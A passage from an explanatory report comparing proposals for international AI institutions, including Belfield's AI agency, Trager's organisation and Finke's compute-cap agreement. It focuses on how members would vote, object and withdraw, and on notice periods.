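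The two approaches can coexist. Belfield notes that the AI summits had a larger track that included China and a smaller track for US allies that could settle more detail. The ten governments could invite Chinese institutes to comment on drafts and try out the published parts of the test, without giving them a vote or requiring them to comply. Britain hopes to go further and make "a single set of global principles and standards" the main subject of its G20 presidency, according to LBC. The G20 includes both China and the United States, but it works by consensus, so either could block the text.

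### How would proposed AI institutions decide?

Published proposals for international AI institutions describe what the institutions should do in more detail than how members would settle disagreements. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear facilities. The AI agency would grow out of the network now called NAAIMES. If the testing institutes agreed on the steps for a particular evaluation and put them into their national rules, those steps would become a standard. France's national AI commission similarly recommended a World AI Organization to define binding standards and how to audit them.

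Belfield contrasts this agency with a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation. Their organisation would certify whole countries, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities, while Belfield's would monitor individual companies and data centres. Certifying countries would be easier for governments to accept, but it might miss a badly run laboratory in a country with good laws.

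In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) pays closer attention to deadlock and exit. The proposed agreement would cap the computing power developers may use to train a model. Within five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and the parties would have to agree to them.

| Proposal | Voting | Objection | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's AI agency | Institutes agree on best practice; no voting rule specified | No procedure specified | Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips |
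| Finke's limit on training | All parties agree on how to relax the cap, or a chosen subset does | A party can withhold its agreement, unless a subset decides | Four months' notice after extraordinary events |

Neither proposal includes a rule under which an objector can record its dissent but is still bound. The Oxford Martin proposal for the UN's scientific panel allows notes of dissent, but only on reports.

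Belfield's chip restrictions would give most countries a strong reason to stay in the agency. They would work less well against the United States, which is home to the leading chip designers and many leading AI developers. The same is true of D in the hypothetical case if it also controls the chips.

In Finke's plan, parties that can't agree on how to relax the cap may extend the agreement by two years or end it. If they can't agree on an extension either, the agreement would presumably lapse after five years. A party that wanted to train larger models could then escape the cap by refusing every proposal. Finke suggests that if unanimity looks too difficult, a chosen group of signatories could decide instead, which would remove the veto of everyone outside that group.

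Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far, because a member that saw an outsider catching up would need to respond in time. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. The New START nuclear treaty required three months, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

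For a testing standard, the notice period should be long enough to stop a government from leaving just before its companies release a dangerous model. If D had given four months' notice on 1 June 2026, it would have stayed bound until 1 October, and the standard would have covered every release in the table from June onwards. With one month's notice, D could have left before Mythos 5.1 came out.
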